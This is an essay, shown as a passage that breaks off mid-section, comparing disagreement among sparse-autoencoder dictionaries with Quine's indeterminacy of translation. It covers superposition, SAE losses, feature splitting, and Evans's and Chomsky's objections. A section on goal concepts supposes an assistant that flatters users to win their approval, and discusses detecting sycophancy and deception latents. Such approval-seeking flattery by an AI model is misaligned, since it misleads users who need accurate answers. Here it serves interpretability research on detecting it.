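# Disagreement among sparse autoencoders and the indeterminacy of translation

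## Sparse dictionaries and Quine's radical translation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, as a short list of active units. People then give the units labels such as "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into parts people can understand.

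Two SAEs trained on the same network usually produce different lists of features. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in 1960. Two people translating an unknown language could each write a manual that fits everything its speakers are disposed to say, and the two manuals could still contradict each other. Quine held that in such a case there is no fact about which manual is correct. If SAEs differ in the same way as Quine's manuals, a finding that some model "has a concept of deception" is partly a finding about the SAE that researchers happened to train.

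### Why neurons are the wrong place to look

A language model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces an activation, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later layers have only these vectors to work from, so the vectors must contain whatever the model has computed about a passage.

In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, but most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

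The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five input variables of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five variables were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

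A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept interferes with its neighbours, making them look slightly active too. Concepts that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint false readings. Recovering concepts is harder with a purely linear method. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active concepts needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of active concepts.

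Superposition is not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. When Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without it, the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain this, they consider one on-off neuron that must help predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three answers otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two answers, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. They therefore gave up on redesigning the network and turned to decomposing the activations after training.

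That decomposition leans on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues made popular: networks represent concepts as directions, and an activation is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a homely picture of it, an activation with a large component along each of "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn". (One might already wonder whether "Matterhorn" is a further item on that list or just what the others add up to.)

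The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version says that *every* concept a network uses is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to it. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and three other language models represent numbers on a spiral when they do two-digit addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for models of this type. The weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, has plenty of support, though Lee and colleagues object that it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. An SAE can use only directions, so it must cover a circle like the one for weekdays with several of them, and nothing in a smooth circle determines where one should stop and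 the next begin.

Whether a network's representation looks linear also depends on which concepts researchers test for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the activations, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers used the same network and board but tested for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy rose to 99 percent, so the poor result had come from using the wrong vocabulary.

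### From vector to code

An SAE looks for the directions without being told what to look for. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation *x* with *d* numbers, and an SAE with *n* learned units, or latents,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, compares the remainder with *n* learned patterns, and adds a learned threshold to each comparison. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The result, *z*, is the code, which has one strength per latent and is mostly zeros. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the code. The full set of directions is the dictionary,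 which normally has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

With that many directions there are endless ways to build the same vector, so training needs a reason to choose among them. The reason is sparsity. The usual loss is

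$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent strengths times a constant λ that the researcher picks. The quantity of real interest is the *number* of active latents, but minimising that directly is computationally intractable, and the sum of strengths stands in for it. The substitute has a side effect. Since strength itself costs something, training pushes every active latent below the value that would rebuild the activation best.

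Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK rule. The encoder keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is reconstruction error alone. The researcher picks *k* instead of λ. In their experiments, TopK gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. A common problem with TopK is that latents "die". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a latent that stops being selected stops receiving any training signal. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7 percent in their largest SAE when they used them.

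In a toy example, activations have three numbers, the SAE has four latents, and each latent's encoder pattern equals its decoder direction. When the model processes the word *contrat* in a French lease, the activation is (2.5, 1.0, 0.3). The SAE subtracts an offset of (0.5, −0.1, 0.1), which leaves (2.0, 1.1, 0.2). For each direction, the encoder multiplies these numbers by the corresponding numbers in the direction and adds up the products.

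| Latent | Direction | Label | Raw reading | Code with L1 (λ = 1) | Code with TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | French text | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | contracts | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | numerals | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | tax law | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth reading is interference. Nothing in the passage concerns tax, but the fourth direction partly overlaps with the second, so it picks up some of the second's signal. The TopK rule discards this reading. The decoder then returns (2.5, 1.0, 0.1), which differs from the original by 0.2 in the last coordinate, a squared error of 0.04.

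The L1 version removes the same two latents with a threshold of −0.5, but also subtracts 0.5 from the survivors. Its squared error is much worse, at 0.54, but its total loss is 0.54 + 2.1 = 2.64, whereas the TopK code would have a loss of 0.04 + 3.1 = 3.14 under the same formula. Shrinking the survivors lowers the total loss because, for a single latent with a raw reading *a*, the strength that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is *a* − λ/2.

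The equations contain no words, so the labels are added afterward from outside. A person, or often another language model, reads the passages on which latent 1 fires most strongly, sees that they are all in French, and writes "French text".

Suppose a second SAE has a latent that points along (0.88, 0.48, 0) and is labelled "French contracts". At a strength of 2.28, this one latent rebuilds almost exactly the vector that latents 1 and 2 built together. Large dictionaries often contain narrow latents of this kind where smaller ones have a broad latent, an effect known as feature splitting. We can't determine from the reconstruction error on this activation whether the model was representing French *and* contracts, or French contracts. Requiring better scores overall wouldn't be enough either, because Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input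 could rebuild every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, and would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are really composed of such units or whether the units are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no official position but leaned towards the first answer.

### The linguist in the jungle

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a field linguist trying to translate a language that nobody has translated before, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

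The linguist won't learn much by waiting for speakers to volunteer remarks. Suppose the language has separate words for animals, white things and rabbits. If speakers use only one of these words at a time, the linguist can't tell that the first applies wherever the third does. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker answers yes or no, which requires knowing which answer is which. In Quine's example, the answers are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist repeats the speaker's own statements back, and the answer that usually follows is probably "yes". This guess may be wrong, and if later translation goes badly, the linguist can drop it and start again.

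This procedure yields what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a given speaker at a given time. It is the class of stimulations that would prompt assent, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. He speaks of stimulations instead of rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same "yes". If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, translating one as the other is as secure as any other conclusion from samples. The linguist can use similar methods to find the native equivalents of "not", "and" and "or", and to identify the sentences that speakers accept whatever happens.

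Most of a language cannot be translated from assent and dissent alone. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts what people say into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and matches them with English words and constructions. Quine calls the matches analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a translation manual, a dictionary and grammar that assigns English sentences to infinitely many native ones, including countless sentences that no stimulation could test. The manual must fit the evidence from assent and dissent, but Quine's thesis is that many manuals could fit all of it, and everything the speakers would be disposed to say in any circumstances, and still give incompatible translations. He wrote that for the typical analytical hypothesis there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". This is a stronger claim than underdetermination, which means that the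 evidence fits several accounts but allows that one of them may be true.

Quine admitted that he could not produce two such manuals. Known languages already have a tradition of translation, and writing a rival manual would mean redoing the entire job from scratch. His thesis therefore rests on argument, without a worked example. An SAE with its labels is a translation manual in a fairly literal sense, because it systematically maps activations to concepts. A second manual is much easier to produce with SAEs, since it takes only one more training run, and researchers can compare the two directly.

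The parallel also has a weakness, because Quine kept the linguist outside the speaker's head, while interpretability researchers look inside the network. He said that looking inside the head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he was interested in the public use of language. Interpretability researchers can read every number in the network and change any of them to see what happens. Quine did not think that brain physiology would remove the indeterminacy, but that claim needs a separate defense for networks.

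### Words and whole sentences

Even after the linguist has translated the sentence "Gavagai", the word *gavagai* could still apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. Speakers would say "yes" on exactly the same occasions in each case. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing to a rabbit also means pointing to a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which native expression means "is the same as". If the linguist instead translates that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answers fit rabbit stages just as well. A change to one entry in the translation manual compensates for a change to another.

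Linguists have a rule of thumb that a short word probably refers to the whole rabbit rather than its parts, because the whole stands out more. Quine had no objection to this rule as long as nobody mistakes it for a law about how the speakers behave. The same caution applies to the sparsity term in an SAE's loss. The researcher chose this term, which favours codes with few active latents, and we need separate evidence to tell whether it also matches something in the network.

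Ten years later, Quine (1970) complained in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* that readers had taken the rabbit example to be the argument for the indeterminacy of translation. The example shows at best the inscrutability of reference, which means that nothing settles what a *word* picks out. The whole sentence "Gavagai" has a perfectly good translation, because "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning and can replace one another without loss.

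Indeterminacy of translation proper concerns whole sentences. It arises when two manuals translate the same native sentence into English sentences that are in no sense equivalent and may even differ in truth value. Quine's example is a foreign physicist. Suppose two physical theories contradict each other but agree on every possible observation. One translator might then be able to interpret the physicist as believing the first theory, and another, with about as much contrivance, as believing the second. Asking the physicist more questions would not help, because the answers would also need to be translated.

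Sometimes a choice about how to interpret words changes whether a sentence is true. Quine takes an example from Gilbert Harman about two ways to define numbers as sets. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so "3 is a member of 5" is true. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number's only member is the number just before it, so the same sentence is false. Ordinary arithmetic is the same in both versions. Quine grants that the example is limited, because nobody outside set theory would think the sentence made sense.

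Both problems have counterparts among dictionaries. One dictionary might have separate features for "French" and "contracts", while another has a single feature for "French contracts". This resembles the choice between translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit parts". Both codes reconstruct the same activation, and an analyst could use either without saying anything false about the text the model is reading. The difference may matter no more than whether a place is described by street address or by latitude and longitude. It would be more serious if two dictionaries that did equally well on every available test supported contrary statements about what the model believes or will do, because a safety researcher would then have no way to choose between them.

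### Goal concepts

The statements that matter most for safety are about goals. A goal concept is one that appears in a correct statement of what a model is trying to bring about. For example, an assistant that often flatters its users may be trying to win their approval, or it may be trying to serve their interests and misjudging how to do it. "Approval" is a goal concept if the first explanation is true, and "interests" is one if the second is. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in most conversations, but to different behaviour when the user would be happier with a wrong answer.

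Calling a concept part of a model's goal requires evidence that the concept helps select what the model does across situations, as an aim does. Lee and colleagues list sycophancy and deception among the concepts that SAE researchers have found as directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. That alone is little evidence about the model's aims, because any model that can follow a spy novel has to represent deception.

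Dictionaries are attractive because they seem to offer a way to get such evidence. Bricken and colleagues expected that a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for a particular concept, show that the network uses that concept to produce a given output, and change behaviour predictably by turning the concept up or down. In a famous demonstration of the last, researchers strengthened the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. If "the user's approval" had its own latent, researchers could in principle check whether it was active while the model decided to flatter, then weaken it and see whether the flattery stopped.

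All of this assumes that the dictionary divides the model's concepts the same way the model does. Suppose one SAE has a single latent, "the user is pleased", that fires for both approval and real benefit, while another SAE has a separate latent for each. An analyst needs the second SAE to state the difference between the two goals, but still has to show that the network treats approval and benefit as distinct.

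## The argument that there is no single correct dictionary

An analyst has to use a particular dictionary to show that a network separates the user's approval from the user's benefit. A follower of Quine would object that an equally good dictionary might not separate them, and that nothing makes either dictionary the correct one. The objection rests on an analogy between SAEs and radical translation.

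| Radical translation | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| A native sentence | An activation |
| The pieces into which the linguist cuts sentences | The directions in the dictionary |
| The English words that the linguist matches with those pieces | The labels |
| The translation manual | The dictionary together with its labels |
| Answers to "Gavagai?" | Reconstruction error, and changes in output when an analyst alters an activation |
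| A preference for short, direct translations | The sparsity term |

The linguist and the analyst both divide something into pieces and say what the pieces mean. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, urge interpretability researchers to keep these two tasks separate, using two terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item that carries the information, such as a direction in activation space. Its *content* is what it represents, such as French text. A dictionary without labels is a proposal about vehicles only. Two analysts could agree on every direction and still disagree about content, if one labels a latent "the user is pleased" and the other labels it "the user has written something polite".

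The analogy is weakest when it comes to evidence. A linguist can ask "Gavagai?" and a native speaker can agree by answering "Evet", but an analyst can't get agreement from an activation. The closest equivalent is to add a latent's direction to an activation, or subtract it, and see whether the model's next words change as expected from the latent's label.

### Three premises

The argument runs as follows.

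1. (Equal fit) Several dictionaries fit the evidence equally well, and none fits it better.
2. (Conflict) These dictionaries are incompatible.
3. (No deciding fact) No further fact makes one of them correct and the others wrong.

Therefore no dictionary is the correct one.

What the premise of equal fit claims depends on what counts as evidence. Quine distinguished past observations, past and future observations, and all possible observations, including those that nobody is around to make. His argument needs the last. In physics it is hard to say what "all possible observations" means, but for a language model they form a definite, finite set, because the model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a limited input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and passages of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible inputs, and the network has a definite activation at each position in each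 of them. Researchers compare dictionaries on a tiny sample of these inputs. Dictionaries that fit the sample equally well may not fit the whole set equally well. The premise would be false if one dictionary clearly fit the whole set best, or if someone proved that only one dictionary can satisfy the stated conditions.

Whether two dictionaries score equally well can also depend on λ, which sets how much weight the researcher gives to sparsity relative to accuracy. One dictionary may rebuild activations more accurately while another uses fewer latents, and the two then tie only at some particular weighting.

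The argument also requires the dictionaries to conflict, since otherwise they could all be correct. Two dictionaries can list different latents without conflicting, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine in his later work largely stopped insisting that rival theories contradict each other. He counted them as rivals if nobody could reduce one to the other term by term and sentence by sentence. By that standard, two dictionaries would not conflict if a fixed rule could turn every code in one into the matching code in the other.

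Quine also considered a simpler solution, which he credited to Donald Davidson, of treating the clashing terms as different words that happen to sound alike. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* objects that an account that is false as its author meant it stays false however we reinterpret it afterwards. With SAEs, renaming is often harmless. If latents called "French" in two dictionaries fire on slightly different passages, we can resolve the disagreement by calling them French-1 and French-2. But renaming doesn't help if the two dictionaries lead analysts to opposite predictions about whether a model will flatter a user who needs criticism, because those predictions are about the model.

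One suitable fact would refute the premise that no further fact decides which dictionary is correct. The obvious candidate is that the network's later layers compute with one dictionary's directions and not with another's.

The premises may hold for some differences between dictionaries and fail for others. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* distinguishes macroindeterminacy, where equally correct translation manuals assign radically different meanings to a sentence, from microindeterminacy, where they differ only in fine detail. It could easily be indeterminate whether a latent stands for contracts alone or for contracts and leases, but still determinate that it has nothing to do with deception.

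One can also reject the search for a single correct dictionary without being a sceptic. Williams and colleagues do so by analogy with biology, where nobody asks whether the organ, the cell or the molecule is the true unit of an animal. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in some explanations and explain it in terms of ion channels in others. Williams and colleagues think feature splitting troubles researchers only because researchers assume that a network has one natural decomposition. They would rather judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view several dictionaries may be correct, so the premise that they conflict is false. The comparison with biology depends on how well the levels fit together, though. Biologists can explain how cells make up organs, but whether the latents of a large dictionary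 make up those of a small one in the same way is an empirical question. Pluralism also doesn't help an analyst whose two dictionaries lead to opposite predictions about the same behaviour, since at most one of the predictions will come true.

### Why Quine thought more evidence would not help

Without the premise that no further fact decides between dictionaries, the argument would show only that we may never find out which one is correct. Quine argues for the stronger conclusion with the example of a foreign physicist, whom translators can interpret as believing either of two rival theories, A or B. A physicist at home faces an ordinary scientific choice between the theories, and Quine supposes that this physicist chooses A. The physicist at home then has a complete account of the world, as far as physics goes, but nothing in A determines which theory the foreign colleague believes. Because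 translation remains open even after the physical theory is chosen, Quine called indeterminacy "additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

Quine considered what might guide the translator. One translation might be shorter and more direct. Or both might need such roundabout rules that the translator would sooner conclude that the colleague believes neither theory, or has no coherent theory at all. The choice is harder when both translations need a moderate amount of contrivance, at different points, and come out about equally good. Quine thought the translator would then simply keep whichever system came to mind first. If two dictionaries tied in this way, everyone would use the vocabulary of whichever one a laboratory happened to train and label first.

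*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states the difference more exactly. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence. They are physically equivalent if they are compatible with all the same arrangements of the fundamental physical states. Mere underdetermination is possible because accounts can agree on the evidence but differ about the physical facts, and then at least one of them is false. Indeterminacy is possible if accounts can agree on all the physical facts and still differ. Even then, there is no fact of the matter about which account to choose, but some statements within them can still be true or false. An analyst who labels a latent "Arabic script" when it fires only on French is mistaken, even if Quine's thesis is correct.

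In physics and neuroscience, the available evidence falls far short of the facts. For an artificial network, the evidence can be nearly complete, because the facts inside it are its weights and activations, and an analyst can record them all. The premise that two dictionaries fit the evidence equally well is therefore much harder to satisfy if the evidence includes everything about the network. If two dictionaries still tied on all that evidence, no undiscovered fact inside the network could settle which was correct. Only facts outside it might, such as what its training text was about. The usual scores, reconstruction error and the results of a handful of interventions, use only a small part of this evidence, so a tie on them leaves most of the relevant facts unexamined.

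Quine thought that how much indeterminacy of translation someone must accept depends on where they think evidence leaves a choice of theory. Someone who thinks this happens only in the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself extended it to talk of ordinary objects. A similar gradation seems reasonable for SAEs. It is hard to believe that no fact decides whether a model represents Arabic script, because that label can be checked directly against the text. It is easier to believe this about "approval" or "deception", which are unfortunately the concepts that safety researchers care about.

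### Chomsky's objection

Noam Chomsky thought Quine was not justified in concluding that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. In "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he granted that many theories fit any set of data. But we don't infer from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. If linguistics is an empirical science like the others, then when two translation manuals fit the data equally well, it should follow only that linguists have not found, or cannot find, the evidence that would decide between them.

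Quine answered that Chomsky had overlooked the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy, and had given no argument against it. He wrote that translation would remain open even given "the whole truth about nature". His reply depends on his version of physicalism, which holds that nothing happens in the world without some change in its microphysical states. If two translations both fit all the physical facts, then on this view there is no further fact about which one is correct.

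Physicalism alone does not establish Quine's conclusion. The encyclopedia gives temperature as an example of a legitimate fact that is not fundamental. No single molecule has a temperature, but the average kinetic energy of the molecules fixes the temperature of the gas, so statements about it can be true or false. Someone who believes in correct translation can likewise say that the physical facts fix meaning, in some way we can't yet spell out. To rule this out, Quine needed the further claim that the only physical facts relevant to translation are facts about what speakers say and are disposed to say. Robert Kirk argued that this leaves Quine with a dilemma. If Quine assumes that only agreement between observation sentences could make a translation correct, he has already assumed indeterminacy, and the example of the two physical theories adds nothing. If he does not assume it, the example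 does not show that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

The objection is stronger against the argument about SAEs than it was against Quine. Quine ignored what happens inside the head because he was studying the public use of language, but someone analyzing a network has no similar reason to ignore anything. A follower of Chomsky can therefore test a dictionary like any other hypothesis about the network, and treat a tie between dictionaries as a reason to run more experiments.

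A follower of Chomsky still has to explain what fact makes a dictionary correct. We know what to measure for temperature, but for dictionaries there are several proposals, which can disagree. The correct dictionary might be the sparsest, the one whose directions later layers use, or the one that best predicts the effects of interventions. Until researchers have a reason to prefer one of these standards, two researchers can pick different dictionaries and each be right by a different standard. This conclusion is weaker than Quine's, but it still leaves researchers far from having found *the* concepts of a model.

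### White rabbits and French contracts

Gareth Evans attacked Quine's account from a different direction in "Identity and Predication" (1975). Calvo Garzon discusses the attack at length in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999). Evans accepted that translators could use any manual that keeps a conversation going, but he thought a theory of meaning has to do more. It must explain how speakers understand sentences they have never heard before by showing what each part contributes to the whole. Translating *gavagai* as "undetached rabbit part" works while the word stands alone, but runs into problems when speakers combine it with other words.

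Suppose the natives have a word that we would translate as "white", and they answer "yes" to "White gavagai?" only when they see a white rabbit. In *Gavagai again*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2007) condenses Evans's problem for reading "gavagai" as "rabbit part" into three options for what the "white" word applies to. If it applies to white things, the natives should also say "yes" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If it applies to parts of white rabbits, they can't use it of a white house. If it applies to parts of any white thing, they can use it of a white house, but they should again say "yes" to the brown rabbit, because its white foot is a white thing and has parts.

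Defenders of Quine have found ways around this. Christopher Hookway proposed that the word has one meaning beside *gavagai* and another elsewhere, and Calvo Garzon shows that, after some repairs, a theory of this kind agrees with all the natives' answers in Evans's examples. But such a theory is complex, because someone who wants to translate every noun in the same perverse way needs one clause for cats, another for paper, and so on without end.

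Evans held that the structure of a theory of meaning should mirror a causal structure in the speakers, so he did not think that complexity was only a matter of taste. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of it has a hundred rules, one per sentence. Another has twenty-one: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for joining them. The two agree about what every sentence means. Suppose a speaker has a stroke and no longer understands "Fa". If the other ninety-nine sentences are unaffected, that supports the theory with a hundred rules. If the speaker has also lost every other sentence containing "F" or every other sentence containing "a", that supports the theory with twenty-one.

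This applies to dictionaries almost unchanged. With ten languages and ten kinds of document, one dictionary might have twenty latents, including "French" and "contracts", and combine them in pairs, while another has a hundred, including "French contracts". Both can rebuild the activations, so reconstruction error doesn't show which one matches how the network works, but a version of the stroke might. An analyst could train the network a little further on French contracts alone, then check whether its handling of French recipes and German contracts has also changed. Changes in both would suggest that the network works with reusable parts. The analyst should not use either dictionary to make the change, because deleting a direction labelled "French" will probably disrupt the network's handling of all French text whether or not the network treats French as a unit.

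Evans's standard also reveals a bias in how SAEs learn. In the toy example of the French lease, one latent for French contracts could nearly replace the separate latents for French text and contracts, with less total strength. Using the single latent lowers the L1 penalty and frees a place in a TopK code. Training can therefore favour the hundred narrow latents, if the dictionary has room for them, even when the network itself uses twenty reusable ones. The dictionary that keeps the fewest latents active on each input can differ from the one that captures the structure Evans wanted, which explains how speakers go on to new combinations.

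A clear result from the stroke test would count against the premise that no further fact decides between dictionaries, at least for the choice between twenty latents and a hundred. It would do less to settle the latents' labels. Calvo Garzon constructs a rival translation, exactly as simple as the ordinary one, on which *gavagai* applies to undetached parts that make up 99 percent of a rabbit. No such part of a brown rabbit with a white foot is white, so "white" can keep its usual meaning. The rules combine just as they do in the standard theory, so no stroke would distinguish the two translations. In Williams and colleagues' terms, evidence about recombination bears on the vehicles but can leave their content open.

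Approval and benefit are in some respects easier to tell apart than rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. There cannot be a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, so the natives will never see one without the other. Robert Williams notes that this is why it doesn't help much to say that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Approval and benefit may be hard to separate in the conversations a model usually sees, but a user can approve of bad advice, and can benefit from an answer that annoys them. An analyst can write such conversations and record the model's activations.

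### Where a network differs from a speaker

The most obvious difference is that the analyst can look inside the network. Quine doubted that looking inside a brain would settle a translation. He thought it reasonable to expect a separate physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind "every purported distinction" that we can draw in everyday psychological language. This is good advice for anyone labelling latents. English has separate words for approval and benefit, but it doesn't follow that a network represents them separately. An analyst can still investigate whether a particular network does.

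Philosophers had a version of this dispute in the 1990s, about much smaller networks. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell wanted to compare what two networks represent even if they have different numbers of internal units. Their method, as Calvo Garzon describes it, ignores the individual units and compares the distances between each network's representations. For example, a network with one unit might represent three things at 0, 50 and 100, and a network with two units might represent them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances between the first and second, first and third, and second and third things are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network, and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. The correlation between these two lists is about 0.91, so the networks arrange the three things in a similar way. When Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with between one and ten internal units to classify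 colours, the correlations were very high regardless of size.

Paul Churchland took such results as the beginnings of an objective theory of translation between networks. Calvo Garzon replied that they still allow more than one translation. A network that has learned sentences about white rabbits and white cats could have the same pattern of distances as one that has learned sentences about white 99-percent rabbit parts and white 99-percent cat parts. An analyst who had only the distances couldn't tell which network was which. Similarly, the exact arrangement of a dictionary's latents relative to one another is compatible with more than one way of labelling them, unless the analyst also uses facts about how the latents relate to text and behaviour.

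Intervention is more informative than geometry, but it helps to choose between the dictionaries only if they lead the analyst to use different vectors. Later layers receive the activation, not the code. If an analyst adds either the single latent for French contracts or matching amounts of the separate latents for French and for contracts, the network gets almost the same vector and responds in almost the same way. The vectors differ when, for instance, the analyst tries to remove the French and keep the contract.

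A second difference is that Quine could assume that the natives spoke a language, with sentences they held true or false. An activation is not true or false in any obvious sense, so two dictionaries cannot give it translations with opposite truth values, as two manuals can for a sentence. The conflict has to come from what analysts go on to say about the model. If activations had no parts with stable meanings, no dictionary would be correct, but for a less interesting reason than Quine's, because there would be nothing to translate. The Othello network is some evidence against that possibility, since a linear probe probably could not have distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" if the activations held no organised information about the board.

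However, information can be organised without being a language, which affects how far Evans's objection applies. According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols inside the head. Calvo Garzon argues that if this is true of people, psychological simplicity could favour the ordinary translation of *gavagai* even over his 99-percent rival. If people think more as neural networks do, he argues, it favours neither. Large language models may differ from the networks he had in mind, which were small and processed simple sentences, but it would be premature to assume that their internal representations are structured like sentences just because they produce sentences.

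Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because we would need a way of reading its activations to check the answer. The idea of asking resembles objections to Quine listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which hold that people know what they mean by their own words and that a theory denying this must be wrong. A language model will readily answer questions in English about whether it wants approval, so we would not need radical translation. But its training text is full of people describing their motives, so it could produce a fluent answer whatever its activations were doing.

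The last difference is that an optimisation procedure, rather than an interpreter like the linguist, produces an SAE. The linguist chooses sensible translations, partly because it is natural to assume that the natives, like us, believe in rabbits and not in collections of rabbit parts. Training an SAE involves no such assumption, which removes one source of bias. The bias returns when a person or a language model labels the features with familiar words.

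Some of the disagreement among SAEs may also come from errors left by optimisation. Quine's rival manuals both fit everything that the speakers are disposed to say, whereas every practical SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activations. Two students who have each learned half of a language will translate the same page differently, but nobody would infer that the page has no correct translation. Disagreement among SAEs supports Quine's conclusion only if it persists as the dictionaries improve, judged by some better measure than reconstruction error alone.

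## How dictionary size changes the concepts found

The obvious way to improve a dictionary is to make it larger, because more directions leave less of each activation unexplained. A larger dictionary adds new concepts, but it also changes the concepts that a smaller one finds.

Bricken and colleagues noticed this with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent can help the model predict the next token, because adjacent digits usually form a single token and so a lone digit is rarely followed by another. The researchers understood the third latent only after they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text, and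 they had not been looking for a distinction between base64 that encodes text and other base64.

Narrower latents also raised the probability of a narrower range of next words. One latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in writing on machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set with broader latents. If they were right, the choice of size would matter little. However, they also saw latents at one size split and merge to form the latents at the next, a more complicated pattern than a broad concept dividing into narrower ones.

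### Splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers now distinguish three effects. They are easiest to define if we treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary divide up the inputs of one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses this as $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$, where $\theta$ is the broad latent's set of inputs and the narrow latents' sets $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ barely overlap. For example, a latent for punctuation marks might split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

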